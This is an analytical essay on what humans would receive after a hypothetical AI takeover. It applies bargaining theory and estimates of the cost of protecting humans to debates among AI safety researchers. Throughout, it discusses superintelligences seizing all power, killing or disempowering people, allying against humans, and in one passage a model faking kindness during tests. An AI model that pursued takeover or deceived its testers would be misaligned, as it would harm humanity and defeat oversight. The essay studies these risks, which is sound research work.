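# How much humans would receive when an AI that cares slightly about them bargains with AIs that do not

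## The question and the bargaining ideas it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which superintelligences, artificial systems far more capable than humans, end up holding effectively all power. Much of the writing on the subject is about a single superintelligence, whose goals would determine what happens to humans. If several superintelligences with different goals took over, they would have to divide the world among themselves, and what happens to humans would depend on the terms of that division as well as on their goals.

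The simplest case has two AIs. AI A gives some small positive value to what happens to the humans now alive, and AI B gives it no value, positive or negative. Neither can defeat the other without heavy losses, so both would rather divide the reachable resources (the Sun's output, the planets, eventually other stars) by agreement than fight over them. Humans cannot fight, trade or leave, so they have no power of their own. The question is what they would receive under the agreement.

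Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, helps to find the steps missing from two quick answers to this question. One is that A cares about humans a little, so perhaps they get a little, or perhaps half of that after A bargains with B. The other is that humans get nothing because A and B make the deal without them. Below, a *caring AI* is one like A, however slight its caring, and an *indifferent AI* is one like B.

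### Dividing a surplus

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the sale of a house as an example. Aruna owns the house and will accept no less than £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off and determines how they divide the £20,000 surplus that the sale creates.

A *utility function* describes what a party wants by giving every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the party prefers. Aruna's number might be the pounds she receives above £50,000. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, also required the function to cover gambles, so that a coin toss between two outcomes gets the average of their numbers. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling all of Aruna's numbers would still describe the same preferences. Two utility functions alone therefore can't show which party wants a thing more, which makes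 it hard to add A's goals to B's.

A utility function can include concern for others. A's can include a term for human survival alongside A's other goals. B's has no such term, so in the two-AI case human interests affect the negotiation only through A's term.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. If Aruna and Mohan don't agree, there is no sale and neither gains anything. If they are also equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to split the surplus evenly, at a price of £60,000. Now suppose the housing market may pick up while they haggle. If it does, their deal is off, but Aruna will sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan will find another house that leaves him £7,000 better off. Each now insists on gaining at least as much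 as they would from that fallback, which leaves £10,000 of the surplus to divide. Splitting that evenly puts the price at £58,000, so Aruna gets £2,000 less than before because Mohan's fallback is better than hers.

For A and B, the fallback might be open war, a scramble for territory, or a coexistence in which each takes what it can reach. A also cares slightly about what happens to humans in the fallback. If war would kill them all, war is slightly worse for A than for an otherwise identical AI that did not care about humans, and a party with a worse fallback tends to get a worse deal.

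An agreement is *Pareto-efficient* if no change to it would benefit one party without making another worse off. A sale at £52,000 is efficient and so is a sale at £69,000, since changing the price only moves money between buyer and seller. Failing to trade at all is inefficient. Efficiency therefore does very little to settle who gets the larger share. It rules out more agreements when the parties have several goods to exchange and value them differently. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money, and Jack owns a pen worth 10 to Bill and 1 to himself, so a deal that leaves the pen with Jack is inefficient. In the agreement that Nash derives, Bill gets the pen, a toy and a knife, and gives Jack a book, a whip, a bat and a ball. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it more than Jack does, because Jack has to get something for the pen.

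Like the pen, human survival is worth something to A and nothing to B, but it also uses up resources that both of them could put to other uses. Efficiency counts only the interests of the parties to the deal. Humans are not a party, so an agreement under which every human dies can be Pareto-efficient between A and B. Such an agreement is inefficient only if A would give up more to prevent the deaths than preventing them requires.

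*Bargaining power* is whatever lets a party obtain a larger share. Patience is one source. If Aruna is in no hurry to sell and Mohan desperately needs a house, Muthoo puts the price near £69,000, because Mohan would rather overpay than wait for a lower price. Fear that the talks will break down weakens a party in much the same way. An offer from another buyer helps Aruna only if it beats what Mohan would pay anyway. If he is already offering £60,000, an outside offer of £59,000 doesn't help her, because he knows she would never take it. She gains from being able to live comfortably in the house during the talks. She can also gain by committing herself to a position, as a government does when it promises voters that it will concede nothing and would suffer badly for breaking that promise.

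An AI's bargaining power would come from its resources, its patience and its chance of winning a conflict. Having a good cause would not add to it, so A would not get a larger share of the stars for planning to spend some of that share on people.

### Caring, influence and resources

People discussing this question tend to conflate three quantities. A's *caring weight* is how much A values human interests relative to its other goals, before it bargains with anyone. The *bargaining weight of humans* is how much human interests influence the final agreement. The third quantity is the amount of resources humans receive.

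An example with invented numbers shows that A's concern for humans, the weight human interests carry in the agreement, and the share of resources humans receive can all differ. A gives human interests a hundredth of its concern. The agreement counts A's goals and B's equally, so human interests carry a two-hundredth of the total weight. Humans receive a billionth of all resources, because that is enough to keep them alive and well and A wants nothing more for them.

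Small changes to the example show that humans' bargaining weight is a poor guide to how much they receive. If B is much the stronger party, so that A's goals count for only one part in two hundred of the agreement, the bargaining weight of humans falls to one part in twenty thousand. They still receive their billionth, because fully protecting them adds far more to the joint goal than the same resources would add elsewhere. Now suppose the original weights hold, but A values each star it gives to humans at a hundredth of a star spent on its favourite project, and has no limit on how many stars it would like to spend on that project. Human interests still have positive weight, but humans receive nothing, because A would always rather spend the next star on its project.

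So B's presence doesn't necessarily halve what A would have given humans. Halving the weight of human interests may change nothing, or it may take humans from full protection to none if the weight was only just sufficient before. The outcome depends on how many resources protection requires and on whether a limited amount of resources can satisfy A's concern for humans.

### Where the question came from

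The question grew out of an argument about a single AI. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction from AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argued that a superintelligence indifferent to humans would kill them because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the Sun, and because humans might build a rival superintelligence. He set aside the case of an AI that cares slightly about humans, because he thought producing even that much caring was nearly as hard as solving the whole problem of giving an AI the right goals.

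Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on the same problem, replied in the comments that this was exactly the case to discuss. He argued that an AI gains so little by killing humans that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would determine whether it did so. He also thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, since a head start of a few days can matter a great deal to one AI even if it makes no difference to AIs as a whole.

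The following year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, argued against the popular idea that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he compared expecting them to spare Earth's sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which Arnault can easily afford but will not hand over for a purpose he has no interest in.

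Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, returned to the subject in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He agreed with Christiano that very small motivations could keep humans alive through the AIs' industrial expansion, but listed conditions under which these motivations would not be enough. Under one condition, several AIs compete in an industrial race, cannot coordinate, and would each lose a substantial fraction of their resources by stopping to protect people.

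Yudkowsky and Christiano contradict each other less than the tone of the debate suggests. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but says that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Christiano says that wanting to very slightly would be enough. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care even that much. The sunlight essay fairly describes B, which does not care about humans, and Christiano's comment fairly describes A, which cares slightly, but neither writer worked out what happens when A and B have to agree.

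Commenters under Soares's post did raise it briefly. One objected that the whole post assumes a single AI in charge of the world. Another answered that several AIs could split the universe between them and forget to include humanity in the negotiations. A third pointed out that European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still dispossessed the people they found. The direct literature on A and B still consists mostly of short forum exchanges like these, so most of what one can say about their bargain has to come from applying published theorems in bargaining theory to assumptions made for the purpose. Most of that application is unpublished, and its conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions.

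### The assumptions

The basic case assumes that the AIs hold all the power, can make and keep agreements, and know roughly what the others want. Later sections relax these assumptions, and people who have thought about the subject dispute every one of them.

The harshest assumption is that humans have no power at all. It fits Greenblatt's definition of takeover, under which the AIs seize effectively all power and do not get it through deals with humans that they then largely honour. Some economists would expect humans to keep some leverage over even a far stronger party. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that unrestrained plunder lowers the plunderer's own future income by driving people to flee, and that a superintelligence cannot steal what humans have not yet produced. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also treats humans as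 a bargaining party. It makes the AI's alignment to human preferences an adjustable quantity and examines how much alignment lasting cooperation would need. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on worlds with one or many superintelligences, raises the hope that humans could keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, much as small states do.

All of this depends on humans having something to offer. Soares doubts that they would for long, because a capable enough AI would take its trading partner apart and build a better one from the atoms. The case of A and B assumes he is right about this, so any protection humans get in it comes from A wanting them to have it.

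The question also assumes that two AIs are left to bargain. Soares suspects instead that one system would gain a decisive lead early and cut short any struggle over resources. If he is right, there would be no bargaining, and the winner's values would determine how much humans receive.

The basic case needs the AIs to trust each other enough to make a binding treaty over the stars. One common suggestion is that they could inspect each other's code to see whether a promise is sincere. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* finds this plausible but unnecessary, and sets out to show that AIs with different goals would side with one another against humans for much more ordinary reasons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with human-level ability across the board.) However, an alliance against humans falls some way short of a binding treaty.

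The assumption about knowledge comes from Nash, who idealised his bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed of each other's tastes. He also restricted his 1950 paper to situations in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A and B are not in that position, because they could go to war, and B could harm A by harming humans, even without touching anything A owns.

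The more ordinary worry is that the bargainers may lack full information. In Muthoo's example, only Aruna knows whether her house is sound. She has a reason to say it is sound either way, so Mohan discounts what she says, and a sale that would have suited both of them can fall through. Muthoo adds that parties sometimes strike or go to war, at a loss to themselves, to prove a claim that talk alone cannot establish. How much A cares about humans is also private information. A might overstate it to get B to share the burden of protecting humans, or hide it so that B does not learn how A can be hurt.

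## What slight caring amounts to and what protection costs

Suppose that A, the AI that cares slightly about humans, has the reachable universe to itself, with no B to bargain with. The fate of humans then depends on two quantities. The cost of protection, *c*, is the share of all reachable resources that A forgoes by keeping humans alive in some specified condition. A's willingness to pay, *k*, is the largest share it would give up to protect them. People who have estimated *c* mostly agree that it is tiny. They disagree much more about *k*, and about whether A would use those resources for anything that humans want.

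### The price of sunlight and the price of delay

Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight contains the most concrete figure. An AI that wanted all of the Sun's energy would surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere). Seen from the Sun, Earth covers just under half a billionth of the sky (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), so the AI would give up that fraction of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for Earth's daylight. (The $77 in his comparison is the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion.) Keeping people alive without daylight would take much less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That figure excludes the energy lost in growing food and the energy people need for anything besides metabolism.

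Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's total resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. An AI that develops as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat, and he guessed that keeping Earth liveable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt's estimates are similar. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all resources, and that keeping people only as uploads (brain scans run as software) might take about a trillionth.

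Yudkowsky's half a billionth and Greenblatt's billionth are fractions of different totals. Yudkowsky's is a fraction of one star. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomy paper, estimates that a radio signal sent from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Earth's sunlight is about 2 × 10⁻³¹ of that total and the entire Sun is about 5 × 10⁻²², so A could let humans keep their star forever and lose almost nothing.

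A loses far more from delay, because delay postpones everything else A wants to do. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of anything launched from here. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or some three galaxies out of 20 billion. The proportion is nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. If A's probes leave a month late, A loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it could have reached, which is a quarter of a galaxy, or around thirty billion stars.

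Ord's rate also converts the published fractions into delays. A billionth of all resources corresponds to five years, and a trillionth to less than two days. Greenblatt has described how an AI could keep the delay short by expanding at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pausing to move people into them, and then continuing. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would mean a longer delay, which he expects to be under three years and probably under one.

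| What A gives up | Share | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | the Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| The gain from killing humans | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² | all resources | Christiano |
| Enough to preserve Earth | under 10⁻⁹ | all resources | Greenblatt |
| Enough to keep humans as uploads | about 10⁻¹² | all resources | Greenblatt |
| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | all resources | Ord |
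| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | all resources | a twelfth of Ord's yearly rate |
| The whole Sun | 5 × 10⁻²² | all reachable stars | one star in 2 × 10²¹ |

These figures apply to an AI that does not care when it gets its galaxies. Greenblatt warns that an impatient AI might see a month's delay as a far greater loss. If A discounted the future by only 1% a year, a month's delay would lose it nearly a thousandth of everything it values, about fifty million times the figure in the table. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept deals from humans. (A month's delay can also be a serious loss for an AI that is racing a rival, as a later section discusses.) A patient AI may lose even less than the table suggests. Ord points out that a year's wait makes up for itself if it makes the spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, so an AI that could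 still improve its designs might lose nothing by waiting. Ord's figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

A would also have to stop the people it spared from building a rival superintelligence, which Soares thought would be harder than killing them. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Another commenter there estimated that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the amount needed to keep that person alive. Both answers assume that the AI has already won. During the takeover, killing people might improve its chances, and Greenblatt doubts that slight caring would do much to prevent those killings.

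The value of *c* depends on the condition in which humans survive. The conditions that require the AI to give up the least are also the ones that people are most likely to refuse. Greenblatt thinks a slightly caring AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and let their bodies be destroyed. He counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Soares expects most people to regard the destruction of their body as death, even if a copy of their mind runs later.

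### Three forms of caring

Suppose that *c* is a billionth, at the high end of the published range, and that A's level of caring about humans, *e*, is one in a million. Here *e* is a thousand times *c*, but whether that is enough depends on how A trades humans off against its other goals.

**Linear caring.** Suppose A values each unit of resources spent on humans at a millionth of a unit spent on its favourite project, however much it has already spent on either. If *h* is the share that goes to humans, A maximises

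(1 − *h*) + *e* × *h*.

For every unit A moves to humans, it loses 1 and gains a millionth, so it sets *h* to zero. It would lose 10⁻⁹ by protecting humans and gain only 10⁻¹⁵. Even if A cared much more, with *e* = 0.99, humans would still get nothing. They would get everything as soon as *e* passed 1.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to buying fruit. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than an apple one time in a hundred. Even someone who likes some variety might be content with their five favourite fruits and never buy apples. The commenter added that a small fraction of the universe is still an enormous amount of material, and that an AI would miss it unless its other goals had diminishing returns. Another commenter thought that most AIs would prefer a world with humans to the same world without them. But a preference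 that applies only when all else is equal would not settle the AI's choice, which would be between a solar system with humans in it and one full of computers.

**Satiable caring.** Now suppose A wants the humans who exist to be alive and well, and wants nothing more for them once they are. It values their protection at *k* and gets no credit for half measures, so it maximises

(1 − *h*) + *k* if *h* is at least *c*, and (1 − *h*) otherwise.

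A protects humans whenever *k* exceeds *c*. If *k* is a millionth, A gives up the required billionth of its resources, a thousandth of what it was willing to give up. Doubling *k* would bring humans nothing extra. If *k* were a ten-billionth, A would not protect them, although it might still give up enough for uploads. Humans receive a planet or a shelter rather than the billionth itself, most of which consists of galaxies that drift out of reach while A waits.

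A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described the danger as the difference between caring a little and caring enough. An AI might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival when the economy is taking the Earth apart and air and food have become expensive manufactured goods.

An AI can value human lives and still accept very little delay to save them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every living human it kills, gains 10 points for every star that humans get to use, and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses itself. This AI would never give humans a star for their own purposes, but it would lose as many points by killing all eight billion people as by giving up eight million stars. The reader concluded that it would slow down its industry to keep them alive. But eight million stars are only 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the reachable total, so at Ord's rate the AI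 would wait about ten minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at about four stars instead of a thousandth of one.

**Proportional caring.** Economists often use a formula called Cobb–Douglas utility for a buyer who spends a fixed fraction of their income on each good, however rich they become. Applied to A, it is

*h*^*e* × (1 − *h*)^(1 − *e*).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives *e*/*h* = (1 − *e*)/(1 − *h*), which holds when *h* = *e*. Humans therefore get a millionth of everything, which is about 20,000 of Ord's 20 billion galaxies and a thousand times what protecting them requires. Halving A's concern would halve their share, which would still be far more than they need.

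Taken literally, the formula describes a strange sort of slight caring, because A would be as badly off if humans got nothing as if it got nothing itself. Christiano suggests a more believable way to get the same result, which is to picture an AI's mind as an economy of smaller agents and ask what fraction of them are kind. If the kind ones control a millionth of the budget and spend it on what they want, humans get a millionth, even if the other agents don't care about them at all.

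So the same "one in a million" can mean extinction, survival or 20,000 galaxies. The argument that tiny motivations are enough to save people works only if the caring is satiable or proportional. Greenblatt replied to the fruit example that by slight caring he means being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, whereas the shopper only slightly prefers having apples. This clarifies the term but doesn't settle which of the two an AI would have. The commenter expected AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to resemble the shopper. Greenblatt thinks the other kind of caring is natural because humans have it. He says even people who judge most things by total outcomes probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

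That is probably true of most people, but nobody has ever been offered a galaxy. Yudkowsky argues that when friends seem to have no wish to rule the universe, this proves little, because they have never had the chance. Human kindness towards the weak has likewise only been tested against fairly small temptations.

Even an AI with *k* well above *c* might fail to act. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want humans to live, know that it wanted this, and never get around to arranging it. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better able than a company to attend to such priorities.

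A rival's power would affect the three forms of caring very differently, as the next section shows.

### Caring about the wrong thing

A might also spend a thousand times the resources needed for protection on something other than the people now alive. Christiano and Soares argued about this at length in the comments on a later post by Soares.

Christiano defines kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping the weak agents around it get what they want. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has been able to study, and they have some of it. People care a little about what cows want, and they kill cows because doing so serves some other purpose. He thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak creatures existed. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be about $100 a year, and he expects most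 societies to spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences are as messy as human ones, their many loosely connected parts give many chances for one to be kind. Training would hardly remove a preference that takes so few resources to satisfy. Developers also train AIs to imitate humans, who are kind, and to seem kind themselves.

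One objection to this is that humans have mistaken a quirk of their own for a general law. Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it, so humans did not pick kindness to ask about just because they happen to have it. He took more seriously the objection that developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept working on them as they became smarter. He thought this difference would matter only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

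Soares conceded that an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling the preferences of existing weak agents in exactly the right way might well give humans an enjoyable future, but he had doubts about whether an AI would do it in the right way. He called the trait "pseudokindness" because "kindness" has too many pleasant associations, and he pointed out that many dispositions would fit the definition. An AI might grant people's wishes in a way that left only the most careful people alive and well. It would also have to decide what babies want, including whether they want to grow up.

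Soares also denied that humans are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. In the comments on his earlier post, he had told Christiano that people who set out to preserve nature might well change it to end the suffering of wild animals. An AI that preserved humanity in the same spirit would end up with an improved copy, and Soares does not count that as sparing anyone.

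Yudkowsky and Soares give many more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI's preferences to interfere with each other, so that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to change them. Humans with better technology would probably change nature too, starting with the mosquitoes that kill children. Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. It might grant every wish that fitted a small energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. It might upload everyone and leave them alone, and the first person to master the simulation would rule it until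 the stars died out.

The authors offer these as illustrations, not predictions, since they doubt that an AI would care about humans even this much. They claim more generally that an AI with some human-like values is very different from an AI with all human values at a low weight. Only the second could be relied on to treat people well once it had satisfied its other goals.

If they are right, the effect on humans is worse than a reduction in *k*. Suppose A's concern for humans is satiable, and an edited human satisfies it slightly better than a living one for the same resources. A will then use everything it sets aside for humans on edited humans. The same happens if a substitute is equally good and needs fewer resources. An AI that cares about human minds but is indifferent to bodies will choose uploads that need a trillionth of the available resources over bodies that need a billionth,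 however large *k* is. Living people's protection depends on how much more A would give up for them than for the nearest substitute. If A cares about what existing people want, there may be no substitute, because replacing or remaking them against their will would go against that concern.

Christiano thinks the caring would probably be of that last kind. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it hates the help will normally try something else. He allows that some utilitarians, who aim for the greatest total welfare, might press on, but he thinks most people would ask the creature what it wanted and would not murder it once they learned that it objected. He imagines a weaker species debating what humans will do when they arrive. One member hopes that humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe to live in as they please. Another is sure that humans will remake their society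 in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the second is plainly too gloomy about humans. He argues that respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their independence, and that one can know people would rather live without a complete theory of what they would want on reflection. He agrees that an AI willing to devote only a trillionth of its resources to humans might keep them as stored or simulated minds, but he does not think anybody would have to die if it devoted a billionth.

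Soares then narrowed his objection. He worried less about help that people would hate than about help they would welcome at every step but that would lead somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He thought that if people get power before wisdom, it is easy to wreck them by doing what they ask. Another participant replied that a helper with this worry could leave them alone. By the end, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

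Others in the discussion doubted that concern for existing people would last. One compared it to the concern people once had for the gods in the sky, which they lost as they came to understand the world better, without feeling that they had betrayed their values. An AI that thought for long enough might similarly see no reason to favour the beings who happened to be there already. Another participant disagreed, arguing that an AI that started with any kindness would foresee this danger and steer its own development away from it.

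Christiano and Soares both reasoned from one example, humans, but interpreted it differently. Christiano treats respect for what others want as a fairly simple trait that a mind could easily pick up. Soares considers it one of a great many possible arrangements, most of which would leave humans dead or unrecognisable. The three forms of caring cannot settle this disagreement, because they all rest on the assumption that *h* is spent on the right people in the right way.

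### Trying to produce slight caring on purpose

The researcher Lukas Finnveden has proposed that people work on making slight caring more likely, as a backup in case developers fail to give AIs the right goals and the AIs seize power. He would much rather developers succeeded, but if they fail, he would like the AI to care enough to give humans a small utopia, even if it used most of the universe for its own ends. He thinks an AI that cared about resources everywhere would have to give up only a tiny fraction of them to do this, and that it could probably stop humans from competing with it without making them much less happy.

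The proposal begins with experiments on how training data, prompts and training methods shape an AI's personality, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on. Finnveden hopes that some traits, perhaps including a lack of spite and a mild wish for humans to do well by their own standards, turn up fairly often without precise steering. If so, developers might be able to encourage these traits even if they could not make an AI reliably accept correction or share all human values. As a last resort, they could train several models under different conditions, test them all, and deploy the one with the best character. Treating AIs decently might also help, because an AI that had absorbed a sense of justice might then be better disposed towards people.

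Some traits on his list would change *c* or the form of the caring more than its strength. An AI that cared a great deal about what happened on Earth in the next few years would give up more of what it wanted by keeping humans, so he would like to make that preference less likely. He also suggests favouring AIs with diminishing returns to resources, mainly because other powerful parties would find them easier to deal with. Diminishing returns could also help humans directly. If the last galaxy adds almost nothing to A's favourite project, even linear caring at one in a million may be enough for A to use that galaxy for people.

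Finnveden acknowledges that this could easily fail. Developers cannot give an AI a real chance to take over the world and see how it treats people afterwards. Training might change its behaviour only in situations that resemble the tests, and a capable model might work out what the testers wanted and fake it. Soares's objection adds another difficulty, because a model that behaves kindly in every test could still have one of many kinds of pseudokindness. The plan also needs a middle range of ability, in which developers can instil rough goodwill in an AI but cannot give it the right goals outright. If Soares is right that slight caring is nearly as hard to produce as the right goals, that range hardly exists.

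Partial success could also be worse than none. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that people who talk about AIs keeping humans alive rarely mention fates worse than death. An AI that cares about humans in the wrong way might keep them in a condition they would hate until the stars burn out, which an AI that does not care about them would have little reason to do.

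## How bargaining power becomes weight on human interests

Once A has to share the universe with B, what humans receive depends on both how strong A is and how it cares about them. In the simplest kind of agreement, A gets a share *s* of the resources, B gets the rest, and A may spend some of its share on protecting humans. The AIs could also replace themselves with a single successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. A would then have a weight in the mixture instead of a share of the resources, and it might fail to save humans it would have saved under a division.

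### How much a weak party can expect

Nash did not try to describe haggling. He listed conditions that an agreement between two rational parties should meet, and proved that only one agreement meets them all. The parties leave no mutual gain unclaimed. If their situations are mirror images they gain equally, a condition that Nash described as equality of bargaining skill. Deleting options they would have turned down anyway makes no difference to what they choose, and neither does rescaling a utility function. The agreement that meets these conditions, the *Nash bargaining solution*, is the one that maximises

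(A's utility − A's fallback) × (B's utility − B's fallback).

In this formula, a party's bargaining power depends only on its fallback and the range of possible deals. Suppose a war between A and B would destroy a fifth of all resources, and A would have a 1% chance of winning the rest. Ignoring A's concern for the people who would die in the war, A's fallback is worth 0.8% of all resources and B's is worth 79.2%. An agreement saves the fifth that war would destroy. If the parties can transfer something they both value at a constant rate, Nash's solution gives them equal gains, so each gets half of that fifth on top of its fallback. A therefore ends up with 10.8% of all resources.

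That may be too generous to A. An AI with so little chance of winning might not be able to do that much damage, and if war would destroy only a thousandth of everything, A's share falls to just over 1%. A and B may also differ in bargaining skill. Later economists allowed for this by giving each gain an exponent, so that the parties maximise

(A's gain)^α × (B's gain)^(1 − α).

A now receives a fraction α of whatever the agreement saves. In models where the parties take turns making offers, α depends on their relative patience. If B discounts the future three times as fast as A, α is three-quarters. If α is a hundredth, A gets exactly 1% in the example above, no matter how destructive the war would be.

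### Power as the chance of winning

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) treats that last result as the normal case. He argues that when factions compete for total control, each should expect a share of the compromise close to its chance of winning outright. That chance depends roughly on a faction's resources and how much it could still grow. A small faction that expects to grow should therefore be wary of settling early, much as a start-up's founders might refuse the first offer to buy it. Tomasik accepts that this amounts to "might makes right". He sees no way to stop the stronger parties from getting more of what they want, though people may feel that everyone deserves an equal say.

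This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't follow from Nash's conditions, under which a weak party with a destructive fallback can do much better. Tomasik himself uses Nash's solution in a detailed example. In it, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to remove most of them because the animals in them suffer. Each side scores outcomes from 0 (the other side wins everything) to 100 (it wins everything). The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight, so fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists.

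Both sides can do better by compromising than by fighting because their goals aren't exactly opposed. The ecologists may care most about diversity and large animals, so the welfarists could remove insects and leave the elephants. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists' highest possible score is 100 minus a hundredth of the square of the welfarists' score. The product of the two sides' gains is then greatest when the welfarists score about 33 and the ecologists about 89.

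Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different conditions that also lead to a single agreement. They rejected the condition that deleting options nobody chose never changes the agreement, and required instead that a party should not lose when the range of possible deals improves in its favour. In their solution, each side gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made if the other had settled for its fallback. The welfarists could have gained at most 24.7 and the ecologists at most 16. Each gets about 55% of that, which puts the scores at 33.5 and 88.8, almost the same as Nash's. When A and B divide resources that both value at a constant rate, the two solutions agree exactly. So the choice between these solutions affects humans much less than what happens if the talks fail.

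John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 concerns the goal that a group should pursue once it acts as one. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate it for two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. If the parties agree about the probable results of every policy the machine could follow, a Pareto-efficient policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum,

*w* × (A's utility) + (1 − *w*) × (B's utility).

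The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point on a chart, with one party's expected utility along each axis. The machine can toss a coin to choose between any two policies, so the region of possible results has no dents. At any efficient point, a straight line can therefore touch the region's edge without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights on the two parties' utilities.

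Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Different weights pick out different efficient policies, and the parties still have to bargain over which one to adopt. In Tomasik's example, the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and get an outcome worth 33 out of 100. The line that touches the curve at Nash's solution gives their goals 40% of the weight. That figure depends partly on the scale, since doubling all the welfarists' scores would cut their weight to 25% without changing the deal.

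| Approach | What the parties maximise or equalise | Where power enters |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | the product of the gains | the fallback |
| Nash solution with unequal power | the product of the gains, each with its own exponent | the fallback and the exponent |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain | the fallback and the best each could hope for |
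| Harsanyi's weighted sum | the weighted total of the utilities | only through the choice of weights |

### From A's share to what humans receive

However A obtained its share *s*, how it uses that share may depend on the form its caring takes. As before, I assume that preserving Earth takes a billionth of all resources and that A's level of concern is one in a million. I also assume that A has to cover everything this takes, including whatever B loses by waiting. The theorems above are not about humans, so the results below are applications of them that depend on these assumptions.

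With proportional caring, humans get *e* × *s*. Preserving Earth would take about a billionth of all resources, or twenty of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, mostly because of delay. If A has 1% of everything, humans get 10⁻⁸, or about 200 galaxies, which is ten times what preserving Earth requires. If A has only a ten-thousandth, they get 10⁻¹⁰, or two galaxies, which is too little. At Ord's rate, two galaxies would make up for a delay of about six months, which would be long enough to move people into shelters if Greenblatt's estimates are right. Uploading people would take about a hundredth as much, so they might lose Earth and their bodies but still own a galaxy or two.

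If caring is proportional, A's power therefore determines the outcome. Earth survives if *s* is above *c*/*e*, which is one in a thousand, and uploads survive if *s* is above one in a million.

With satiable caring, A's power may not matter. Suppose A values resources at a constant rate, so that it would give up a millionth of the universe to protect humans whether it owned all of the universe or a hundredth of it. Protection requires only a billionth of the universe. That is a ten-millionth of A's resources if A owns 1% of the universe, and a hundred-thousandth if A owns a ten-thousandth. A would willingly give that up in either case. It protects humans whenever *k* exceeds *c* and its share is large enough to supply what protection requires.

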